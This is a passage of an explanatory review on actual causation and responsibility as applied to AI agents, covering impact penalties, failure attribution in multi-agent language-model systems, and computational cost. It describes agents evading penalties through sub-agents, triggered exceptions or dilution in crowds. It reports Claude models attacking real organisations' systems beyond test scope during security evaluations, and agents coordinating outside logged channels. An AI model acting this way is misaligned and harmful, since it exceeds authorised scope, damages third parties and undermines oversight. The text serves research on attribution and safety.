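Directing the correction at the cars that created the risk cut crashes by about three quarters, while making every car equally responsible slowed traffic and barely reduced crashes. This is good evidence that attribution can be useful, although it comes from one simulator and three training runs. The result also concerns risk rather than actual causation, since a car can be responsible when no crash happens.

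Attributing results to individual agents doesn't always improve training. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained several agents to describe different regions of a medical image and another to combine their descriptions. Giving every agent the same reward worked better than rewarding each one by how much worse the final report was without its contribution, because the individual rewards were noisy.

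*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also removes one agent at a time and treats an agent as redundant if the result is no worse without it. This is the but-for test again, so if two agents each find the right answer, both may get no credit.

A shared reward is reasonable when the designer controls every agent. It is less suitable when people cause some of the changes, because a shared penalty for everything that happens makes an agent clingy.

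Attribution can also stop an agent from exploiting exceptions to its rules. For example, a robot that must not move shelves unless a fire alarm is sounding could set off the alarm and then move a shelf. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) deals with this by penalising an agent when the agent, rather than an outside cause, made a rule stop applying. The program keeps a record of this for the rest of the run, so the agent can't escape the penalty by waiting.

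### Remote effects

A penalty for harms attributed to the agent might cover far too much. Suppose a robot takes one route instead of another and delays someone by a second, which changes whom they meet and eventually which accidents happen. The robot is then a but-for cause of countless remote changes, many of them harmful.

This matters less than it seems for an agent with ordinary knowledge. If both routes have the same chance of leading to some distant accident, the expected penalty is the same for both and doesn't affect the robot's choice. If omissions are exempt, though, the robot could avoid the penalty altogether by standing still. A penalty based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness avoids this problem, because it counts only increases in the probability of harm compared with an alternative.

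This reply fails for an agent that can foresee remote effects in detail. Suppose it knows that the short route will lead to a broken vase in another town in ten years and the long route won't. The 5-point penalty outweighs the 1 point it loses by going round, so it takes the long route. An agent like this would base its everyday choices on distant consequences that its designer couldn't see.

The designer could ignore effects beyond a fixed number of steps, as Mu and Najib do and as Teng and colleagues do with a limit of five. This makes the calculation manageable, but it gives the agent a reason to delay harm until after the limit. Nobody has shown how to choose a limit that excludes the butterfly effect but still includes the harm from a slow poison.

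### Crowds

A penalty scaled by responsibility can also be too small to deter harm. Each agent's penalty shrinks as more agents join in, so with more than five agents at the light shelf, each does better by pushing than by going round.

This is a practical concern for systems built from many AI agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator agent that has authority over its sub-agents but can see little of their reasoning. The sub-agents control what they do but don't know the wider context, so neither they nor the orchestrator is clearly responsible for the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that some failures can't be traced to a single point because they come from behaviour that no agent shows by itself.

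One solution is to penalize every agent that is part of a cause by the full amount. Herlau's method works much like this, because it doesn't divide blame by the number of causes. If it used degrees of responsibility, an agent that lit a fire together with ten other people would lose only 100/11, or about 9 points. Camping unsafely would then leave the agent with about 11 points, compared with 10 for camping safely and taking no blame.

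However, penalizing each agent for all the damage can deter worthwhile joint projects. Suppose six robots can each gain 3 points from a joint job that does 5 points of damage. The job is worth doing because the total gain is 18 points. But if each robot's penalty is the full 5 points, each loses 2 points by taking part and the job doesn't get done. If they split the penalty equally, each gains about 2.2 points. A designer therefore has to choose between a split penalty, which fails to prevent some joint harms, and a full penalty, which deters some useful joint work.

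An agent can't always reduce its penalty by getting others to join in. Suppose the robot invites five others to push with it, and they come only because of the invitation. If the model includes the invitation, we need to change only the invitation for the fall to depend on the robot's push. The robot's degree of responsibility is then 1/2 instead of 1/6. Pushing would earn it 7.5 points, so it goes round instead.

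### Measuring options instead of causes

Later in 2018, Turner decided that the dilemma between clinginess and getting others to do harm came from thinking about "effects on the world" at all. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve, without determining who caused what.

The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be quite arbitrary. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could achieve that goal after taking an action and after doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences between these estimates, counting gains as well as losses. Turner scales it by the effect of a tiny act, such as making one paperclip.

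Suppose one of the extra goals is to have the vase standing at the end of the day. If the robot is alone and pushes the shelf, it can no longer achieve this goal, so it gets a penalty. If the visitor has already broken the vase, the robot couldn't achieve the goal whatever it did, so it gets no penalty. If the visitor is about to break the vase and the robot can prevent this only by locking the door, locking it also brings a penalty, because it increases what the robot can achieve. The robot therefore has little reason to be clingy. It also has no reason to get others to do harm for it, because the penalty doesn't depend on who does the harm.

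Turner reports encouraging results in small gridworlds, including versions of the sushi and conveyor-belt tests. But the method shares a weakness with the inaction baseline. If the visitor is certain to break the vase and the robot can't stop it, the robot can push the shelf too without affecting its ability to keep the vase intact.

It also protects people only indirectly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that it preserves the agent's own options. Turner uses these as a stand-in for what people can achieve, which would be harder to measure. If the robot steps on the visitor's glasses, it may still be able to achieve all its extra goals, in which case it gets no penalty.

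A robot can also avoid the penalty by building a sub-agent. Suppose one of the extra goals is stacking pallets, and the robot could score 0.90 on it if it tried. It builds a helper that pursues this goal and scores 0.85. The robot's best achievable score is still 0.90, so this goal adds nothing to its penalty, even though the helper is now stacking every pallet in the building. Turner had argued that creating a powerful successor would count as much as being one, because the measure does not depend on culpability. An attributed penalty would count any damage the helper does, because the helper would not exist without the robot.

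## How well do these methods attribute real failures of AI systems?

A designer has to set an impact penalty before the agent acts. After something goes wrong, developers, insurers and courts have a record of events and want to know who or what caused the harm. The same definitions of causation and responsibility apply, but researchers can now compare the results with errors they planted and with people's judgments.

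The question of what caused a failure often comes up with teams of agents built on language models. One agent might plan a task, several others carry out parts of it, and another check the result. If the final answer is wrong, the mistake could be in any of dozens of messages.

### One culprit and one step

Researchers usually test failure attribution by giving a language model, called the judge, the log of a failed run and asking it to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately caused the failure. Agent accuracy is how often the judge identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact step.

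*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, along with Who&When, a set of labelled failure logs from 127 systems. The paper's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, ran the test again with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model well behind the best now available. The judge named the right agent in 41–51% of cases and the right step in 26–34%, depending on how it went through the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the step is still harder to identify than the agent with newer methods. Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. For one system in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), step accuracy was 52% when the decisive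 error came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This gives the labels a causal basis, but it also makes every labelled error a but-for cause. The benchmark therefore leaves out overdetermined failures, which require a better definition of causation than the but-for test.

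High scores on it can also be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three language models on 311 of these runs, and the models found the faulty step in 56–59% of them. A simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time found it in all 311. Such a classifier can't detect, for example, that an agent says a book is ready to be placed when an earlier step shows that it never found the book, so it must be picking up traces of how the builders inserted the errors.

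Another such trace is that the agent's written reasoning almost always stops at the faulty step. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

A different benchmark includes both inserted errors and natural ones, which agents made by themselves. A word classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. So language-model judges do more than spot inserted text, but they still miss about half of the errors.

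### Audita

A test with only one right answer can't represent a robot and a visitor who push a shelf together. Du and Chen's system, Audita, allows for several causes, and for none. It works as follows:

1. **Record:** Each message between agents carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and the change it is supposed to bring about. The system seals the record so that later tampering is detectable.
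2. **Model:** The operator specifies the harm, such as a robot coming too close to a person. Each message that may have led to it becomes a variable, with value 1 if someone sent it. A message that someone had a duty to send but didn't, such as an order to halt, also gets a variable.
3. **Gate:** The system discards any message whose intended effect never happened or never reached the outcome.
4. **Grade:** It applies the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version to the remaining messages and gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/k, as Alechina and colleagues do for team plans.
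5. **Re-execution:** It runs the incident again without the proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
6. **Duty:** It checks separately whether each agent broke a duty. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and was also a cause.

Suppose two planners each order a robot to push the shelf, and either push would topple the vase. If both robots push at once, each order has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a safety lock stops the second robot, the second order has no effect and the first has degree 1. The messages are identical in both cases, so a judge that reads only the messages has to give the same verdict.

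The duty check separates culpability from causation, which a single label can't do. For example, an agent that faithfully passes on a bad order may be a cause without being culpable, and the planner whose robot was locked may have broken a duty even though it caused nothing.

### Where the improvement comes from

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams that solved school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The researchers introduced faults and measured each method's responsibility error, which is the sum of the differences between the degrees of responsibility it assigns and the correct ones. For example, if two agents each have degree 1/2 and a method assigns 0 to both, its error is 1.

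| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Deleting one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the duty check | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to them | 0.159 |

Audita's error is just over a quarter of the judge's. But the degrees counted as correct come from the same theory Audita uses, since Du and Chen calculated them with Chockler and Halpern's measure and treated agents that broke no duty as not culpable. A low error therefore shows that the system computes what its designers intended, but not that a court would agree.

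Without its duty check, Audita scores 0.408, the same as deleting one message at a time, which is the but-for test. On these failures, then, all of Audita's improvement over the but-for test came from the duties and none from the 2015 definition.

Duties also explain why nearly all of the failures had joint causes. Du and Chen give the range across three sets of runs as 95–98%, although their counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) put the lowest at 91%. In each joint case, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator failed to do something that would have prevented the wrong answer. The aggregator's failure counts as a cause because the researchers had given it that duty, without which it would be more like one of the 99 other doctors who didn't treat Billy.

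When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever sets that standard has a large influence on the verdict.

The second test used simulated factory incidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on the five main types of accident, including those with two sufficient causes. The judge's average error was 0.303 and the Shapley value's was 0.452. In 300 accidents that had no culprit, Audita identified no culprit, while the judges identified one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

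Judges also struggled with omissions. In one type of accident, a machine strikes a maintenance worker because no one sent the order to stop it. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the agent that failed to send the order. These verdicts are hard to defend under any theory of responsibility.

The factory tests may not include the hardest kind of preemption, in which a backup would have caused the same harm. Deleting one message at a time also made no errors on the preemption cases, so removing the real cause must have prevented the harm, and the other command was apparently not a working backup. With a working backup like Billy's throw, Audita could confirm the real cause only by also holding fixed the fact that the backup had no effect.

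Other results show what Audita needs in order to work:

- **Incidents it can run again:** Who&When contains only logs. On those, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, which is about as good as the judges.
- **A complete record:** When agents arranged 31% of their coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, although it didn't blame anyone wrongly.
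- **Signatures:** Forged messages in an unsigned copy of the log framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. With signatures, the forgeries had no effect. Du and Chen also prove limits on how far insiders can shift blame through messages they really did sign.

Repairs guided by Audita's verdicts prevented 2.4 times as much harm as the same number of random repairs. This result doesn't depend on the theory used for scoring. Random repairs are a weak baseline, but prevented harm measures usefulness better than agreement with Audita's own definitions does.

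### How people assign causality and blame

The formal verdicts can also be compared with those of ordinary people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after dealing with a user. About 50 people read each version of the story and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100:

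| What the user asked for | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Money | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Neither (the AI sought power by itself) | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

If the theft required both the user's request and the AI's action, each is a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1 in both versions of the story. The participants, however, saw a large difference between the versions.

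Some of the gap in the second version may arise because participants thought the theft less likely without the AI (19 out of 100) than without the user (41). But this can't explain the gap in the first version, where they thought the theft about equally likely whichever one was absent and still rated the user 20 points higher than the AI for causality. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little autonomy when it was following detailed instructions.

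The researchers also swapped the two roles and found that participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. The formal definitions can't produce this difference, because they depend only on the equations and not on which agent is the human.

Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered people's causality ratings for the user but not for the AI. Neither degrees of responsibility nor Shapley shares match this result. If all three are but-for causes, each has degree of responsibility 1, so adding the developer should change nothing. Under Shapley shares, adding the developer should lower the shares of both the user and the AI.

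The mismatch doesn't prove that the definitions are wrong, since people may simply be biased in favour of machines or against them. However, some of what people consider is clearly relevant and missing from a bare causal model. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, list five factors from psychological theories of responsibility and blame. Most of them have a counterpart in the formal work:

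- **Intention:** Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define this separately from causation.
- **Foreknowledge:** The degree of blame covers it through the agent's epistemic state.
- **Controllability:** This is close to asking whether the agent could have prevented the outcome.
- **Obligation:** Audita's duty check and the normality ordering both represent it.
- **Voluntariness:** The nearest counterpart is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cost term, since a threat makes refusal expensive. This is the factor that matters when someone breaks a vase at gunpoint.

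Language models cannot yet weigh these factors reliably. Yu and colleagues asked 32 language models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models' answers only partly matched those of two psychology experts, though larger models' answers matched more often.

### Intrusions during security tests

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the testers had asked the models to retrieve hidden data from fictional targets and told them that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems they found online. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*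 (2026) added a fourth incident.

Let N be 1 if the test environment is open to the internet, and A be 1 if the model attacks the real systems it can reach. An intrusion, I, needs both:

- I = N and A

As with the two pushes on the heavy shelf, the misconfiguration and the model's conduct are each a but-for cause with degree 1.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Under the theory, these diagnoses can both be correct, because finding more fault with the model doesn't reduce the causal role of the open connection.

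The list of causes gets longer if we add variables for missing safeguards. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models, and Anthropic found that one model's filters would have blocked all three of the original incidents. Leaving them off was therefore another but-for cause with degree 1. The list is useful for deciding what to fix, since repairing any one of these causes would have been enough, but less useful for deciding who was most at fault.

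What the models believed is harder to establish. Anthropic's investigators went back to particular points in the runs, edited what the model saw or thought, and let it continue. These edits are interventions, and they had different effects on different models:

- **Claude Mythos 5** kept writing that it was in a simulation. At the point where it was about to commit to an attack, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it admitted this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of them, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was real made it abandon its planned route every time.
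- **An unreleased research model** had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. Only 5.5% of reruns from that point ended the same way. When the investigators inserted the thought that the target was real, it always stopped, and when they inserted the thought that everything was simulated, it never did.

So a belief that the target was simulated seems to have clearly affected the research model's behavior, but Mythos 5's stated belief explains much less of what it did. But each rerun uses fresh randomness, so these experiments don't quite apply the but-for test to the original run.

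The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use, as it did for the doctor who prescribed a dangerous drug. At one point, investigators asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. On that belief, its degree of blame for harming a real system is about 0.05. But other copies of the same model, shown the outputs from its run one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. This suggests that the model should have put the probability that its target was real far above 5%, although the 79% is a share of outputs and not itself that probability.

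Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection, so their degree of blame also depends on which beliefs we use. It is close to 0 if we use what they believed, and much higher if we use what they would have believed after checking the connection. Anthropic was investigating itself, but has also given METR, an outside evaluation group, access for an independent inquiry.

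Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a related incident that involved no misconfiguration. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests, which was the institute's standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

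Internet access was again a but-for cause, but it doesn't count as a cause under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, because a test without access would have been less normal than the actual one. The model's conduct does count, because a run in which it stayed within the scope of the test, as it did in the other 34 runs, would have been more normal. In the earlier incidents, isolation was the norm, so both the access and the model's conduct count as causes. The Institute has since stopped giving models internet access as standard, so if the same thing happened today, the access would count as a cause too.

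## How much computation does a verdict take?

An investigator of a past incident can wait an hour for a verdict, but a robot that receives an impact penalty for what it causes needs verdicts while it is learning or choosing what to do, possibly thousands at every step.

### Counting contingencies

Suppose we want to know whether the robot's push caused the vase to fall, and the model has 20 other two-valued variables that might form a contingency. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, we can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. That gives 3²⁰ contingencies, or about 3.5 billion. Under the 2015 version, we can only leave each variable alone or hold it at its actual value, which gives 2²⁰ contingencies, or about a million.

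To test a contingency, we remove the robot's push, solve the model's equations and see whether the vase still falls. At a million tests a second, a verdict takes about one second under the 2015 version and about an hour under the older ones. The 2005 version can take far longer, because AC2(b) requires us to test every subset of a contingency with every subset of the remaining variables returned to their actual values. There can be as many as 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

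Suppose the penalty covers 100 possible changes and the robot chooses among 10 actions. It then needs 1,000 verdicts at each step. Computing them takes about 17 minutes under the 2015 version and 40 days under the older ones, even if we ignore AC2(b).

Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The but-for test requires solving the equations only once, and an event that passes it is a cause under every version. If the push fails the test, under the 2015 version we can still ignore any variable that doesn't depend on the push, because that variable keeps its actual value anyway. In the model that records whose push toppled the vase, this leaves only RT and VT, so there are four contingencies to try. If only 5 of the 20 variables depend on the push, there are 32 contingencies instead of about a million.

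But we can use these shortcuts only to check whether the push is a cause by itself. When the robot and the visitor push together, each push is only part of a cause. To find parts of causes, we also have to consider changing other variables along with the push. Each variable then has three options again, so the count returns to 3²⁰. We must also check that the cause is minimal. In the 11–0 election, where a cause consists of six votes, we have to rule out 62 smaller groups of those votes.

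### The worst case

Computer scientists classify problems by how hard they can become as they grow. A problem is easy in this sense if the time it takes is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Causal verdicts involve several harder classes:

- **NP:** If the answer is yes, some short piece of evidence lets us confirm it quickly. For a single event under the 2015 version, the evidence is a contingency, and we confirm it by solving the equations once.
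- **co-NP:** If the answer is no, some short piece of evidence lets us confirm that. To show that a cause isn't minimal, for example, we point to a smaller part that works and its contingency.
- **Σ₂P:** These problems ask whether there is an x such that something holds for every y. Even if we have the right contingency, we may have to check a huge number of combinations to confirm it. This class belongs to the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", as does Π₂P, in which "for every" comes first.
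- **D₁P and D₂P:** These problems combine two questions and ask whether the answer to both is yes. In D₁P, one question is in NP and the other in co-NP. An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members, since there must be a group of ten and no group of eleven. D₂P combines a Σ₂P question with a Π₂P one.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every case of an NP-complete problem.

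The results below come from *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*:

| Version | Any cause | Single-event cause | What creates the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, two-valued variables | NP-complete | NP-complete | Finding a contingency |
| 2001, in general | Σ₂P-complete | Σ₂P-complete | Finding a contingency and confirming it with AC2(b) |
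| 2005 | D₂P-complete | Σ₂P-complete | The same, plus minimality (AC3) |
| 2015 | D₁P-complete | NP-complete | Finding a contingency, plus minimality (AC3) |

Checking minimality takes no computation under the 2001 version, because every cause is a single event. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved in 2002 that, with two-valued variables, this version's AC2(b) also needs only one check for each contingency. Under the 2005 version, we still have to test every part of the contingency, even with two-valued variables. The 2015 version is a level easier because it has no AC2(b).

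Halpern proves that the 2015 version is hard by turning a logic problem into a question about causes. Suppose a main switch is off. Turning it on lights a row of lamps, and a bell rings if the switch is on and the pattern of lit lamps satisfies some logical formula. To test whether the switch being off is a cause of the bell's silence, we turn the switch on and may hold any of the lamps at their actual value, which is off. The other lamps light up, so we can produce any pattern. The switch being off is therefore a cause exactly when some pattern satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

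A model of a storeroom is unlikely to contain a puzzle like this. The proof shows that no method is fast on every model, unless all NP problems can be solved quickly, but it shows little about how long a typical verdict takes.

### Grading the cause

To find an event's degree of responsibility, we also need the size of the smallest contingency. Chockler and Halpern measure the computation this takes by counting questions to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in a class such as NP in a single step.

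We can find the degree of responsibility by asking the oracle only a few questions. The degree is 1/(k + 1), and k can't exceed the number of variables, so we can ask whether k is at most some middle value and halve the range each time. In the 11–0 election, ten other voters could switch, so k is between 0 and 10. We ask whether five changes are enough (yes), then two (no), then four (no), so k is 5. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, so a model with 1,000 variables needs only about ten.

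Each question to the oracle is about as hard as reaching the verdict itself. The questions are in NP for the 2001 version with two-valued variables, in Σ₂P for the 2001 version in general, and in D₂P for the 2005 version.

To find the degree of blame, we repeat this for every situation the agent considers possible and average the results. With N situations and at most n variables in each, that takes up to about N × log₂ n questions. The situations don't depend on one another, so computers can work on them in parallel. But N can be enormous, since an agent that is unsure about 20 separate yes-or-no facts has over a million situations to consider.

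Sampling is the obvious way to reduce the computation. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which studies software-controlled machines, treats the exact degree of responsibility as intractable in practice and approximates it by sampling random events.

### Using a solver

Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner report in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) that brute-force methods have worked only on models with fewer than 30 variables. They instead translate the question of whether something was an actual cause into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Decades of engineering have made these solvers fast on many practical problems.

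Take the case in which the robot pushes first and the visitor's push comes too late. The formula requires four things:

- The context is unchanged, so the visitor still pushes.
- The robot doesn't push.
- The vase doesn't fall.
- Every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value.

The solver can satisfy the formula only by keeping VT at 0. This is the contingency we found by hand, but the solver doesn't have to check contingencies one by one.

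With this method, Ibrahim and colleagues checked causes in models with more than 4,000 variables in under 5 seconds. Checking minimality could be slow, because the solver might have to list every solution to a second formula. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) avoids this by having the solver find the solution that changes the fewest events in the proposed cause. These checks took seconds in models with more than 8,000 variables, and finding a cause when none was proposed took minutes. For comparison, a causal model of a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002 has 95 factors.

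So a verdict can take little computation even when the model is large. But both methods require two-valued variables and equations without loops, and the optimiser returns only one smallest cause. In the 11–0 election, it would return one of 462 possible groups of six voters and leave out the other five, although all eleven have the same degree of responsibility. A penalty for being part of a cause shouldn't depend on whether the optimiser happens to return a group that includes the robot.

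### Easier models and rougher answers

Causes are easier to check in some models because of the models' structure. Engineers use fault trees to show which combinations of component failures make a system fail, and a standard tree joins these failures only with "and" and "or". *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking a cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the 2015 version but is still NP-complete under the 2001 and 2005 versions.

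A result by Du and Chen helps explain why the 2015 version is so much easier here. They prove that in models where adding an event never prevents the outcome, holding other variables fixed never helps to show that something is a cause. To check a proposed cause, we can therefore remove all its events and see whether the outcome disappears. We then restore each event by itself, and the outcome should return every time. For a cause made up of six votes, this means solving the equations seven times.

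The model of the visitor who pushes too late isn't this simple, because the equation for VT contains a "not". Even in these simpler models, degrees of responsibility can be hard to compute, because we have to find the smallest cause that includes the event, which is NP-hard in general.

Another option is to accept an approximate answer. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) presents search algorithms with adjustable precision. Stopping a search early can only understate a single event's causal role. Finding one suitable contingency is enough to show that the event is a cause, but failing to find one doesn't show that it isn't. The search can also miss the smallest contingency and make the degree of responsibility too low. An impact penalty that relied on such a search would be too lenient.

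*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces yes-or-no verdicts with a graded measure of probability, which is meant to scale better. In a standard example about a traveller in the desert, the measure ranks the possible causes in the same order as Pearl's definition. That may be enough to explain an event, but a designer who based a penalty on this measure would be penalising something other than actual causation.

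### Systems with chance

In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) look for causes in systems where each state leads to the next with some probability. They use the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition, under which a cause must make the outcome more likely than it is in worlds that share the same contingency but lack the cause.

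In the paper's running example, a car tries to drive out of a valley. It has a 34.5% chance of passing through a particular state and then failing, and a 15% chance of failing without passing through it, so that state counts as a cause of failure. However, the paper's formula for the solver seems to use the 50% chance of reaching the state instead of the 34.5% chance of reaching it and then failing. The verdict is the same here, but it could be wrong for a state that the car often reaches but rarely fails from.

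Their first method gives the whole problem to a solver that can also handle arithmetic. The second groups similar states together and looks for a cause in this smaller model. If it finds one, the same cause holds in the full model. If not, it splits one of the groups and tries again. These are some of their results, using the faster of two rules for choosing which group to split:

| System | States | Full model | Grouped states |
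|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar lander | 14,200 | 37 s | 3.4 s |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16 reaching a target speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16 reaching a target altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

Grouping cut the time for the largest F-16 model from 2 hours 40 minutes to under 7 minutes. The gain depends on a good initial choice of groups, and in some small models grouping took longer than solving the full problem.

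Computation time depends on more than the number of states. The F-16 model took over 100 times as long to analyze as the lunar lander model, which had a similar number of states, because the F-16 model had longer sequences of steps and fewer branches. This suggests that analyzing a robot that acts over thousands of steps could be slow.

### One verdict or thousands

Du and Chen's system, Audita, searches exhaustively to grade the messages that led to a failure. It took 0.02 seconds when 2 candidate messages interacted, 0.92 seconds with 8, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. The verdicts were correct at every size, but each extra message roughly doubled the time. If this continued, 20 messages would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days.

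Du and Chen put the limit at about 8 messages if the answer must come within a second. An insurer can wait much longer than a second, and before the search begins, Audita discards messages that had no effect. Audita does more work than Ibrahim and Pretschner's checks because it looks for every minimal cause, not just one.

Even a verdict that takes only a few seconds may be too slow for training an agent. If each training step needed 1,000 verdicts at 5 seconds each, a step would take 83 minutes. With a model small enough to give each verdict in a thousandth of a second, a step would take one second, but a million steps would still take more than 11 days.

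Herlau's program, which trained the camping agent, avoids most of this computation by looking for causes only when the forest burns, in a model with a handful of variables. A designer can do the same whenever an agent learns from harm that has already happened. An agent that plans ahead must predict the verdict for every future it considers, so it can't wait for harm to occur. Its designer can still save time by leaving variables out of the model, but this may change the verdict.

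## How far does the verdict depend on the variables in the model?

Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, an event is a cause only relative to a model, so the same event may be a cause in one reasonable model of a situation and not in another. Halpern and Pearl accept this, and Halpern counts it as an advantage because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the situation. Lawyers already argue this way.

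Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) point out in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once we have chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, because we can in principle check them by intervening. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a serious car crash, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub beside it, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each could be right in a model with suitable variables.

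A modeller chooses which variables to include, what values they can take, which are exogenous and which worlds count as normal. Any of these choices can change the robot's penalty.

### Which variables to include

In the light shelf example, F = R or V. When the robot and the visitor both push, the robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whoever pushes first, because no variable records the order. We can add two variables, RT and VT, to record whose push topples the vase. If the robot pushes first, its degree then rises to 1, because we can hold VT at its actual value of 0. If the visitor pushes first, the equations become VT = V and RT = (R and not VT). The robot's push is then no longer a cause, and the robot's degree falls to 0.

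When the robot pushes first, its degree of responsibility stays at 1/2 if we rule out worlds in which the visitor pushes a standing vase and fails to topple it, or if we use the measure adapted to the 2015 version. In either case, the extra variables can only lower it.

These variables add a fact that matters, so the change is welcome. Other additions are harder to defend. Suppose the pushes coincide, and we add only VA, for whether the visitor topples the vase alone. Then VA = V and not R, and F = R or VA. VA is actually 0, and if we hold it there, the vase falls only if the robot pushes, so the robot has degree 1 and the visitor 0. Adding a variable for whether the robot topples the vase alone, instead of VA, would give the visitor degree 1 and the robot 0.

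*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* describes the same effect with lightning and an arsonist, and defends it on the grounds that a modeller who adds only the variable about the arsonist acting alone cares whether lightning was involved, so the lightning should be the cause. That is reasonable for someone asking about lightning, but less so for a penalty, because the robot's deduction would depend on which question the designer happened to ask.

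In the second case, we keep the order of the pushes the same but describe the visitor's push in more detail. Suppose the visitor shoves the shelf with two hands and a shoulder, and any one of these would topple the vase. If we replace V with a variable for each, then F = R or V₁ or V₂ or V₃. We must now change three variables before the fall depends on the robot, so the robot's degree of responsibility drops from 1/2 to 1/4. If we also keep a summary variable, with V = V₁ or V₂ or V₃ and F = R or V, we only need to make one change, setting V to 0, so the degree is 1/2 again.

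If the model had a separate variable for each of the five pushes and no summary variable, the robot's degree of responsibility would be 1/6, which is low enough for it to push, as it did in a crowd of six. Shapley shares divide blame among agents instead of counting variables, so the robot's share stays at 1/2 however many pushes the one visitor makes.

### Values, background and norms

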